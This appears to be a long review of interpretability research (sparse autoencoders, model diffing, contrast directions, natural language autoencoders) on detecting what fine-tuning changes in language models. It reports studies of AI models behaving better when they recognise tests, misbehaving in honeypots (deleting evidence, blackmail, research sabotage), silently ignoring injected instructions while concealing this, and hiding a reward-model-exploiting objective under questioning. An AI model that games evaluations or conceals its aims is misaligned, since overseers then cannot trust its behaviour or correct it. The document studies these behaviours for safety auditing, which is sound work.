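Raters in different datasets often have opposite preferences. LMArena users vote against refusals, including correct refusals of toxic requests, while HH-RLHF raters prefer the model to deflect unethical requests. Reddit and LMArena users favor jokes, but HH-RLHF raters disfavor them. Developers often mix such datasets, which can train a model toward conflicting behaviors.

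A property's effect also needs interpretation. The examples suggest that raters disliked the topic of sustainability because it was irrelevant to their questions, even though the result looks like hostility to environmental concerns. A model trained on these preferences could still learn to avoid the topic where it is relevant.

The 32 features predict choices with an average area under the curve of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing. A reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B averages 0.766, so the features capture about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. In Community Alignment, at least one of the four active features matched the rater's written explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features correlate with the choices but may not cause them.

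A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the preferred and rejected labels. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe answer in 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. One trained after 1,000 swaps chose it in 46.2%, and its other scores hardly changed. The feature had therefore identified examples that taught the original model to prefer unsafe answers.

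### Reward models built on features

A reward model outputs scores without explanations. One way to explain them is to train an SAE on an existing reward model and look for the features that raise or lower the score, as *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* does with a 7-billion-parameter model. Another is to build the reward model so that its score depends on SAE features.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama 3 model in half, attach an SAE encoder at the cut and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the feature strengths on the response's last token:

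$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

Training on preference pairs adjusts the feature weights $w_i$ and the layers below the SAE, while the encoder stays fixed. A feature for harmful advice received a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations received a positive weight. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3. Replacing the SAE encoder with a random layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4, so the pretrained features help.

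The weights alone don't show why one response beats another. The difference between two scores is

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i w_i\,(z_{i,A} - z_{i,B}),$$

so a feature that is equally strong in both responses cancels. Suppose two answers to a calculus question both activate a "calculations" feature at strength 5, with a weight of 0.8. It adds 4 to each score and decides nothing. A "clear steps" feature with a weight of only 0.2 and strengths of 3 and 1 decides the comparison by 0.4. An explanation should therefore list weights multiplied by differences. It may still be long, because around 190 features can be active on each response in the larger model.

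Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while scores for all other answers hardly changed. This second group combined the rejected answers to safety questions with all the answers to other questions, so the scores for rejected safety answers could also have risen without noticeably changing the result for the whole group. In that case, the edit would not have made the model better at choosing the safe answer.

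The feature names also need careful interpretation. The layers below the encoder keep training, so they can use an existing feature to carry new information whenever that lowers the loss. The researchers reduce this problem by naming the features once this training is finished. Still, the passages that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include a routine offer to answer further questions.

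*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) builds a reward model without changing the language model. It selects 128 SAE features that fire more often on preferred responses and 128 that fire more often on rejected ones. It then measures how far the last token's activation points along each feature's direction, and a small neural network turns these measurements into a score. This requires training less than 1% as many parameters as an ordinary reward model would.

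The accuracy is high on Gemma 2 9B, but it says little about the chosen features:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions do almost as well as the selected ones. Preference information is spread so widely through the activation that a few hundred measurements of almost any kind pick up most of it. A measurement along a feature's direction can also be large when the feature is off. For example, French text at $(1,0)$ gives 0.6 along a "French contract" direction of $(0.6,0.8)$, even if it contains no legal language. The small network combines the measurements nonlinearly, so SparseRM has no equivalent of Zhang and colleagues'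 weights to inspect.

Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalise better than the whole activation. When they used each reward model to filter data for DPO, filtering with SparseRM gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, since each safety dataset had only about 1,000 test examples.

### When the data and the trained model disagree

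If a property predicts raters' choices and its feature grows stronger during training, the training may well have rewarded that property. To test this, a researcher could swap the labels on the response pairs where the property differs most, train again and check whether the feature still grows stronger. This would extend Movva and colleagues' experiment from reward models to the language models trained with them.

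Comparing preference data with what training changed in the model requires measuring both with the same features. Movva and colleagues' features come from a separate embedding model and have no counterpart in the language model's dictionary. An easier approach, used by both Wedgwood and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, is to run the starting model's SAE on the stored responses and count how much more often each feature fires on the preferred ones. Each feature then has one score from the data and another from the change during training.

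The researcher should also measure the change both on the same text for all models and on each model's own answers, because training may make a model write more lists without changing how it processes them.

A mismatch can be harmless, for example if the starting model already had the property that raters favour, or if a feature rises because of the prompts' topics. It can also occur because a property that is easier to learn, such as length, predicted the same choices, or because part of the objective affects the feature without comparing responses, as ORPO's supervised term does. The most worrying case is a feature that rises although raters dislike it, which could be due to conflicting datasets, a reward model that misjudges what raters want, or a misleading label.

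*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes on sparse features of a fine-tuned model to estimate the feedback implicit in its activations, then compares these estimates with the true feedback. This comparison of the feedback as a whole can show that a model has learned something different from what the raters meant, but finding the property responsible requires comparing individual features.

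The same approach could help settle the dispute over SimPO and style. Ferrao and colleagues found that their adapter lowered its loss largely through style features, but they did not measure how well style predicts the preferences in their data. If formatting strongly predicts which responses ArmoRM prefers, the adapter probably learned a real bias in the reward model. Otherwise, its reliance on style more likely comes from how the adapter works.

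## Tracking features during training and before release

AI developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, at intervals during training. Running the same SAE on several snapshots shows when a feature became more active. Developers who do this before release can still change the training. Anthropic has published several examples in its system cards, the reports on safety and capabilities that accompany new Claude models.

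### What grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) compares the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on the others. They then ranked features by how much their average strength per token had risen on several sets of text.

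Four of these sets consist of honeypots, scenarios staged to tempt a model into misbehaving. In one, company emails reveal that a compliance scan will soon expose the model's misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most:

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
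|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | below 10 |
| Rationalism and AI safety | below 10 | 2 | below 10 | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | below 10 | 7 | below 10 | below 10 |

The synthetic honeypots give the clearest result because the researchers measured features only on the prompts. The other three sets include the model's responses, so a feature could have risen just because the model wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Features hardly changed on random pretraining documents but changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, mostly in response to chat formatting.

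Choosing which features to focus on from the rankings still requires judgement, however. A feature for sexual role-play ranked first on financial crimes and fourth on blackmail, and a feature for colons in structured data made the top ten on three of the four sets. The researchers concentrated on the four features in the table, which could be explained by the model recognising tests.

Some of the features that fell suggest a real improvement. On the honeypots, these included one for "mystical" and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Roughly the reverse happened to the toxic persona feature in OpenAI's study of bad advice.

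### Suppressing the features

Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a honeypot seemed to be a test. To find out whether recognising tests affected its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed 14 directions. Four were the features in the table, six were other features for concepts such as fantasy and simulation, and four came from subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as one about a fictional scenario and one about a real one.

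Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often on the synthetic honeypots, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave:

| Test | Mentions a test, unmodified model | Misaligned, unmodified model | Misaligned, highest rate after suppression | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
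| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing ten random features at the same strength on the synthetic honeypots reduced the mentions by less and caused no misaligned actions. With 100 prompts per feature, that is roughly 1,000 responses, so chance is unlikely to explain a rate of 8%. The strengths match only for the SAE features, because the researchers scaled the four contrast directions differently.

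Anthropic also tried this in 50 longer scenarios, with another model playing the other parts. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one scenario, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was violating the policy. Across these scenarios, the modified models mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of their own.

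Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. But the "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud", and many honeypots are about fraud. Suppressing the feature might therefore make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, whether or not it recognises the scenario as a test. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its directions mix test awareness with ethics, since neither the contrasting prompts nor the passages that activate the features seem to be about good or bad conduct. The classifier example also counts against this explanation, because the model clearly noticed the violation. Suppressing the feature in ordinary fraud-detection work would test this more directly.

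The features explain only a little of the model's natural variation. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from the early snapshot and looked at those that did not mention a test. Feature strengths were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of these responses were misaligned.

Anthropic also suggests that misbehaviour fell during training partly because the "fake or suspicious content" feature grew. Suppressing the feature tests this claim indirectly, because suppression can push the feature well below its level in the early snapshot.

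### How training can reward recognising tests

Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios very similar to the synthetic honeypots. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, such training can reward it for recognising tests as well as for behaving well.

Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time when it doesn't. It recognises 80% of the training scenarios as tests, and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. Training could improve its score in two ways:

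| Model | Training scenarios recognised | Behaves well when it sees no test | Score in training | Behaves well in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 90% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| Learns to recognise tests | 100% | 90% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Learns to behave better | 80% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last two models score the same in training, so neither the reward nor a test that resembles the training scenarios can distinguish between them. Comparing features gives some evidence about which kind of learning occurred, and for Sonnet 4.5 it suggests a mixture.

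Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model had apparently learned to recognise when someone was setting it up. Anthropic thinks the ability may have been present near the start of post-training and that training made it more prominent. As support, it cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying evaluations when asked to. If so, this is another case of fine-tuning leading a model to use an existing concept more.

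There is also good evidence that the model's behaviour really improved. Suppressing the same directions caused more misbehaviour in the early snapshot than in the final model, and sometimes more than in Claude Sonnet 4. So the final model had improved in ways that don't depend on these directions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, adds that safety results improved even on tests that the model has no way to distinguish from real requests.

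None of this puts an upper limit on the effect of test awareness, because feature splitting may leave active other directions that represent the same suspicion.

### Claude Opus 4.5: removing the honeypots

Anthropic trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, without any prompts resembling honeypots. The model is therefore a rough test of whether such prompts had caused the growth in test awareness.

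At first the change seemed to work. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports that an early snapshot tested by UK AISI mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. But the rate rose to about Sonnet 4.5's level during the rest of training. Anthropic suspects that training the model to think about the motives behind users' prompts encouraged it to consider testing as one.

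Suppressing test-related directions had weaker effects than in Sonnet 4.5. In the automated audits, it increased misbehaviour modestly, but suppressing random features also did so, to a lesser degree. It made no difference on two of the three older honeypot sets and slightly increased misbehaviour on the blackmail set, where random features had no effect. On tests of sycophancy and of helping to deceive users, suppressing some directions made the model behave worse, suppressing others made it behave better, and suppressing random ones sometimes had effects of similar size.

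Anthropic infers that test awareness matters less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, but it used different directions and tests on the two models. A feature for narrative storytelling had the second-largest increase on two honeypot sets and the eighth-largest on the third. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated these scenarios as low-stakes stories. If so, recognizing a scenario as a story could have taken over part of the role of recognizing it as a test.

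### Watching features during reinforcement learning

The same SAE, which had about 3 million features, also helped Anthropic examine a suspicious response from Opus 4.5. In a test that included fabricated search results about Anthropic, the model answered the user's question without mentioning those results.

A feature for prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) fired on the search results, and one for ignoring such injections fired before the answer. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active. The researchers then found the same pattern in a number of transcripts from a random sample of reinforcement learning. In one, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals and didn't tell the user, while the "holding back" feature was active.

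This links the behaviour to the model's training to resist prompt injections. In many cases, Anthropic wanted the model to ignore injections without comment. The features suggest that it learned to do so in a way that involves concealment from the user, which Anthropic did not want.

The word "concealment" depends on a feature label, but a separate method gave it some support. Researchers had the model continue a document analysing the transcript, and in 12 of 30 continuations the model wrote that the response could count as uncooperative or deceptive. Such checks are useful because labels can mislead. In the same study, a feature labelled as fraud and deception often fired when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in harmless customer-service practice. The feature may respond to any assumed identity, although Anthropic can't rule out that the model treats role-play as deceptive.

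Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set of features through reinforcement learning. On the training transcripts, the features for test awareness and deception did not become substantially more active, although by the end of training the model mentioned tests more often in evaluations. Those transcripts may have given the model little reason to suspect a test, or the chosen features may have missed the relevant change. Stable feature activity on training transcripts is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed elsewhere.

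Activation of a feature for blunt speech rose substantially, perhaps as a by-product of training against sycophancy. A developer could catch this kind of side effect early by monitoring features, then confirm it in the model's answers.

### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to use SAE features in 2026, alongside a growing set of other tools. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) again covers model diffing and the suppression of test awareness. The audit also used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations; attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on the way to an output; and natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions. For the welfare assessment, researchers examined emotion-related SAE features while the model struggled with its reasoning.

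*White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the researchers used gradients to pick out the features that influenced the model's behaviour, such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This method is closer to latent attribution than to ranking features by how much they grew.

By June 2026, Anthropic was measuring a new model's test awareness without SAE features. For *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), researchers used three contrast directions, as they had for Claude Mythos 5, and asked the model how likely each transcript was to be a test. They measured how well each method separated audit transcripts from real coding sessions at Anthropic.

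Both methods separated fully simulated scenarios from real use most easily, but they disagreed about the more realistic ones. The model's own ratings could distinguish real sessions from scenarios built out of them, but the contrast directions could not. The reverse was true for invented scenarios in a real coding environment. Anthropic warns that a contrast direction may pick up irrelevant concepts, and that asking a model for a rating may prompt reasoning that creates a suspicion it did not have before.

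Contrast directions are easier to make than an SAE because they require only matched sets of prompts. They suit a developer who already knows which concept to track, as Anthropic did after Sonnet 4.5. But they would not have put "fake or suspicious content" at the top of a list unless someone had thought to look for it. The Sonnet 5 card has no section on model diffing. Anthropic calls its measurements for this model "lightweight", and Sonnet 5 was less capable than models Anthropic had already assessed, so the omission may reflect the lower stakes more than a loss of confidence in SAEs.

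### Searching for a hidden objective

In these production models, nobody knows every change that an audit should find. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a hidden objective. They taught it about supposed flaws in the reward models used for preference training, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective tried to discover it.

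Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only query the model and failed, which suggests that access matters a great deal. SAE features gave investigators useful leads, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that they needed SAEs.

### When deflection appears

A public replication of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, lets outsiders compare its training stages. It includes three LoRA adapters. The first comes from training on documents about the reward models' flaws, the second from DPO training to exploit those flaws, and the third from further adversarial training to keep the objective secret under questioning.

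James Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, followed four SAE features through these stages. He used 3,573 pairs of responses, one that conceals the objective and one that confesses to it, and subtracted each feature's strength on the confession from its strength on the concealment:

| Feature | Documents | Exploitation | Adversarial training |
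|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Boilerplate self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Possible "hide this" signal | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Feature 57634 (no clear label) | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two features Hoffend associates with deflection showed a clear difference only after the adversarial training. He concludes that the model learned to hide the flaws during this later training, not while learning to exploit them. He warns that a detector built on an early snapshot might miss the concealment in the final model, because different features mark it.

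This is a small study by one independent researcher. It covers four features in one model and includes no steering tests. His choice of features also favours the result, because he took them from a list of 43 that he had already found to be stronger during concealment in the deceptive model. They were therefore likely to look strongest at the end of training. Judging by the dataset's name, its pairs appear to be the ones used for the adversarial training. If so, the differences may partly reflect training on those responses, and new pairs would be a fairer test.

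Hoffend also averaged each response's activations before passing them to the SAE, which can hide a feature that fires on only a few tokens. For example, a feature might have an encoder score of 2 on one token and 0 on nine others, with a bias that subtracts 0.5. Encoding each token separately gives a strength of 1.5 on the first token and an average of 0.15 across all ten. Averaging first gives a score of 0.2, which the bias pushes below zero, so the feature appears inactive. A deflection feature could therefore have been active on a few words at an earlier stage without appearing in the table.

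### What an outside auditor would need

Hoffend could do this work because the weights, the adapters, the response pairs and a suitable SAE were all public. For most commercial models, outsiders have none of these. What an auditor can learn depends on the access the developer gives:

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Tests of behaviour |
| Weights, or activations with a way to intervene | Finding active features and steering them |
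| An earlier checkpoint as well | Ranking the features that changed |
| Checkpoints before and after each training stage | Linking a change to a stage |
| The training data as well | Retraining without suspect examples to find the cause |

Everything below the first row also requires a dictionary that fits all the checkpoints. An auditor with enough activations could train one, but this takes a lot of compute for a large model. Using the developer's SAE takes less compute, but the auditor should then repeat the usual checks of its fit and labels.

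A developer that won't share its weights could run the auditor's texts and interventions itself and return the feature strengths. The auditor would then have to trust that the results were complete and came from the right checkpoints. As one safeguard, the auditor could include a model with a planted behaviour that only the auditor knows about, and check whether the results reveal it.

The Sonnet 4.5 card recommends making audits of model internals a standard part of safety testing before release. The outside testing Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 was more limited. UK AISI had eight days with an early snapshot and reported on the model's behaviour, not its features. The released version mentioned tests somewhat more often than that snapshot, so an auditor also needs access to the final model and enough time to repeat the comparison.

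## Whether simpler tools find the same changes

By mid-2026, Anthropic was measuring test awareness with directions it had built from matched prompts, without an SAE. If simple tools like this find the same changes as an SAE, the SAE may not be worth the effort. Training one takes a lot of compute, its features depend partly on the random seed, and someone still has to name and steer them.

Most published comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods use one model and a concept the researchers chose in advance, and don't involve fine-tuning. SAEs have usually performed worse in these comparisons.

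### Benchmarks with known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could detect a concept in text and steer Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards it, using 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For steering, a judge model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any grade makes the score zero. For detection, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The figures are rounded averages over two layers of each model.

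| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The second method subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. It beat the SAEs at both tasks, even though the concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own features.

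The last two rows suggest that bad descriptions caused most of the SAEs' trouble with detection, because choosing the feature from labelled examples nearly closed the gap. Choosing it this way didn't help with steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that discarding features whose directions have little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with methods that train on labelled examples.

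Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 classification datasets, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test text unlike the training text. Their baseline was to try several ordinary classifiers and keep the one that did best on held-out examples. Adding classifiers built on SAE features to the candidates did not consistently improve results. SAE features sometimes did better on a single dataset, but the researchers found no reliable way to exploit this.

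Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar results on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). The team trained classifiers, then tested them on different kinds of prompts, including jailbreaks. A linear probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team moved away from basic research on SAEs.

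*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives reason to doubt the features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the feature drift paper, compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's knowledge. On artificial data with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

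This matters for model diffing because a dictionary of random directions might also produce a ranked list of features with sensible names. Vetter and colleagues took their control features from the same trained dictionaries as their chosen ones, so steering those controls doesn't rule this out. A harder test would repeat a ranking with a random dictionary and steer its top features too.

### The case for SAEs when the change is unknown

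*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reply in its title. Someone who already knows the concept can compute a direction from examples of it, which unsurprisingly works better than a dictionary trained without those examples. Model diffing starts before anyone knows which concept to collect examples of.

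Some results in model diffing support this, such as the copyright feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken came across in GPT-OSS and the "fake or suspicious content" feature that Anthropic found by ranking changes in Sonnet 4.5. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team that had turned away from SAEs, calls the Sonnet 4.5 work an influential case study.

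But neither study reports trying a simpler tool on the same search, so while they show that dictionaries can find unexpected things, they don't establish that a dictionary was necessary. Results from Kantamneni and colleagues add to the doubt. Their SAE features seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading cues that nobody had been looking for, but ordinary methods then gave similar results. Defending SAEs on this ground requires comparing them with other methods that can be used without knowing the change in advance.

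### Averaging the raw difference

The simplest of these methods subtracts one model's activations from the other's and takes the average. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model and its starting model on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first few token positions $t$, they averaged the difference over $N$ texts:

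$$\bar\delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x'_{n,t} - x_{n,t}\right).$$

They then converted the vector into scores for possible next tokens, much as the model does after its last layer. Separately, they added a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. The top-scoring tokens pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, and the steered text resembled the training data. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and their fine-tuning ranged from false facts and secret words to emergent misalignment. A language model agent with tools identified the fine-tuning much better when given these results than similar agents that could only question the models.

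Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related content on all text, and no example penalises this. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. The method may therefore work much less well on commercial models, whose training data are far more varied.

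Averaging also favours changes that occur everywhere. A constant shift of 0.5 stays at 0.5, while a shift of 5 on 1% of tokens shrinks to 0.05. If a feature rises on some texts and falls equally on others, its average change is zero. A difference SAE can represent these changes separately, so it should do better when fine-tuning changes many things at once.

That advantage has not appeared on narrow fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues report that their Delta-Crosscoder matched but did not beat the approach without an SAE on their ten test models. Averaging takes two passes over some text and no training, so it makes sense to try it first for narrow changes.

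### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, start from a named trait instead, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. From a short description of the trait, a language model writes system prompts that encourage it, others that discourage it, and questions that might bring it out. The researchers collect the answers and subtract the average activation on answers without the trait from the average on answers with it. The result is the persona vector $v$. To measure how far fine-tuning moved a model towards the trait, they project the average change in activations onto this vector:

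$$s = \frac{(\bar{x}' - \bar{x})\cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on datasets that showed the traits to different degrees. Although $s$ is a single number that can be computed without a dictionary, its correlation with how strongly a model expressed the trait after fine-tuning was between 0.76 and 0.97.

Before training, projecting the training examples onto a vector also helped predict which datasets would strengthen the trait. Adding the vector to the activations during training made the final model show less of the trait. The added vector already makes answers that show the trait more probable, so training pushes the weights less in that direction.

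As with Anthropic's contrast directions, a developer has to choose which trait a persona vector will measure. Checking a list of fifty common traits would cover many likely side effects with little effort, and the developer could then use the dictionary to look for the rest.

### Comparing the answers

A language model can also compare the two models' answers to the same prompts and propose general differences, which the researcher then checks on new prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared this approach with an SAE method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They scored the reported differences on how well they held up on new data, how interesting they were and how abstract they were. An improved version of the language-model approach performed about as well as the SAE method, and the differences it found were usually more abstract.

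The SAE method in this comparison also analyses the written answers, passing them through a separate model and comparing the resulting features. The study is therefore a fair test of two ways to analyse text, but it doesn't test features taken from inside the fine-tuned model.

Comparing answers from before and after fine-tuning should work well for common behaviour, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Features measured on the same prompts will often miss the behaviour too. Internal methods do better only when the fine-tuning also changes the model's activations on unrelated text.

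Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more broadly in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An investigating agent then tried to find each model's behaviour using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the agent, so the results depend partly on how well the agent uses them.

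### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace an SAE's list of features with a written description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first part turns an activation into text, and the second turns the text back into an activation:

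$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{x}.$$

Reinforcement learning trains both parts together to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. The description has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation, but the objective doesn't require it to be true or even readable, so training could in principle produce a code that people can't read. In practice the descriptions read like plausible explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they grew more informative during training on three Claude models.

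In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA helped trace a behaviour to its source in the training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker early in the prompt. The researchers guessed that the training data contained English prompts with answers in other languages, and later found such data.

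One test compared NLAs directly with SAEs on a model with a planted flaw, a habit of pleasing reward models. Agents with an NLA identified this underlying flaw in 12% of runs without seeing the training data. The Decoder reports that agents with SAE tools, or with only conversations, "essentially never" did. This is a harder version of the problem in Marks and colleagues' auditing game, because the successful teams there had the training data.

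A success rate of 12% is still low. If runs are independent, ten of them have about a 72% chance of including at least one correct answer, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to work out which run is correct. The agents were also asked only to explain one model, not to compare it with the model it was fine-tuned from. Ranking features by how much they change should help most with that comparison.

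The invented details are a more serious problem. The descriptions get the general topic right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations and numbers only 24% of the time. Suppose a description reads "a medical question about a dose of 40 mg, with suspicion that this is a test". The medical topic is probably right, the dose is probably wrong, and the suspicion needs checking by another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. A wrong SAE label can mislead in a similar way, but it belongs to a fixed direction that other researchers can steer and measure again.

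NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, and they read one layer at a time. To compare two models with one NLA, a researcher would have to check that it fits both, as with an SAE. Otherwise, the descriptions might change because the NLA does worse on the fine-tuned model.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from taking models apart into components, which was historically its main agenda. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now gives priority to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include recent misbehaviour whose causes need investigating, and newer models that solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. These are reasons to want faster answers from interpretability, but they aren't by themselves evidence against SAEs.

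### Reading the neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged one of the original reasons for training SAEs. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models make sense by themselves.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It had long served as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation.

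He proposes that neurons with no single fitting description branched out during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless one knows about the "diy" step.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, since neurons in this kind of model can take large values in either direction. If the two sides were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could differ. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is accepted as a single concept.

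Cammarata's earlier project, at OpenAI in 2023, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to that model and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and a newer model can't explain the rise. It could come from better tools or from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

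Nanda makes that objection. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks several examples still have more than one meaning. He also doubts that neurons can give a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron might contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires with another.

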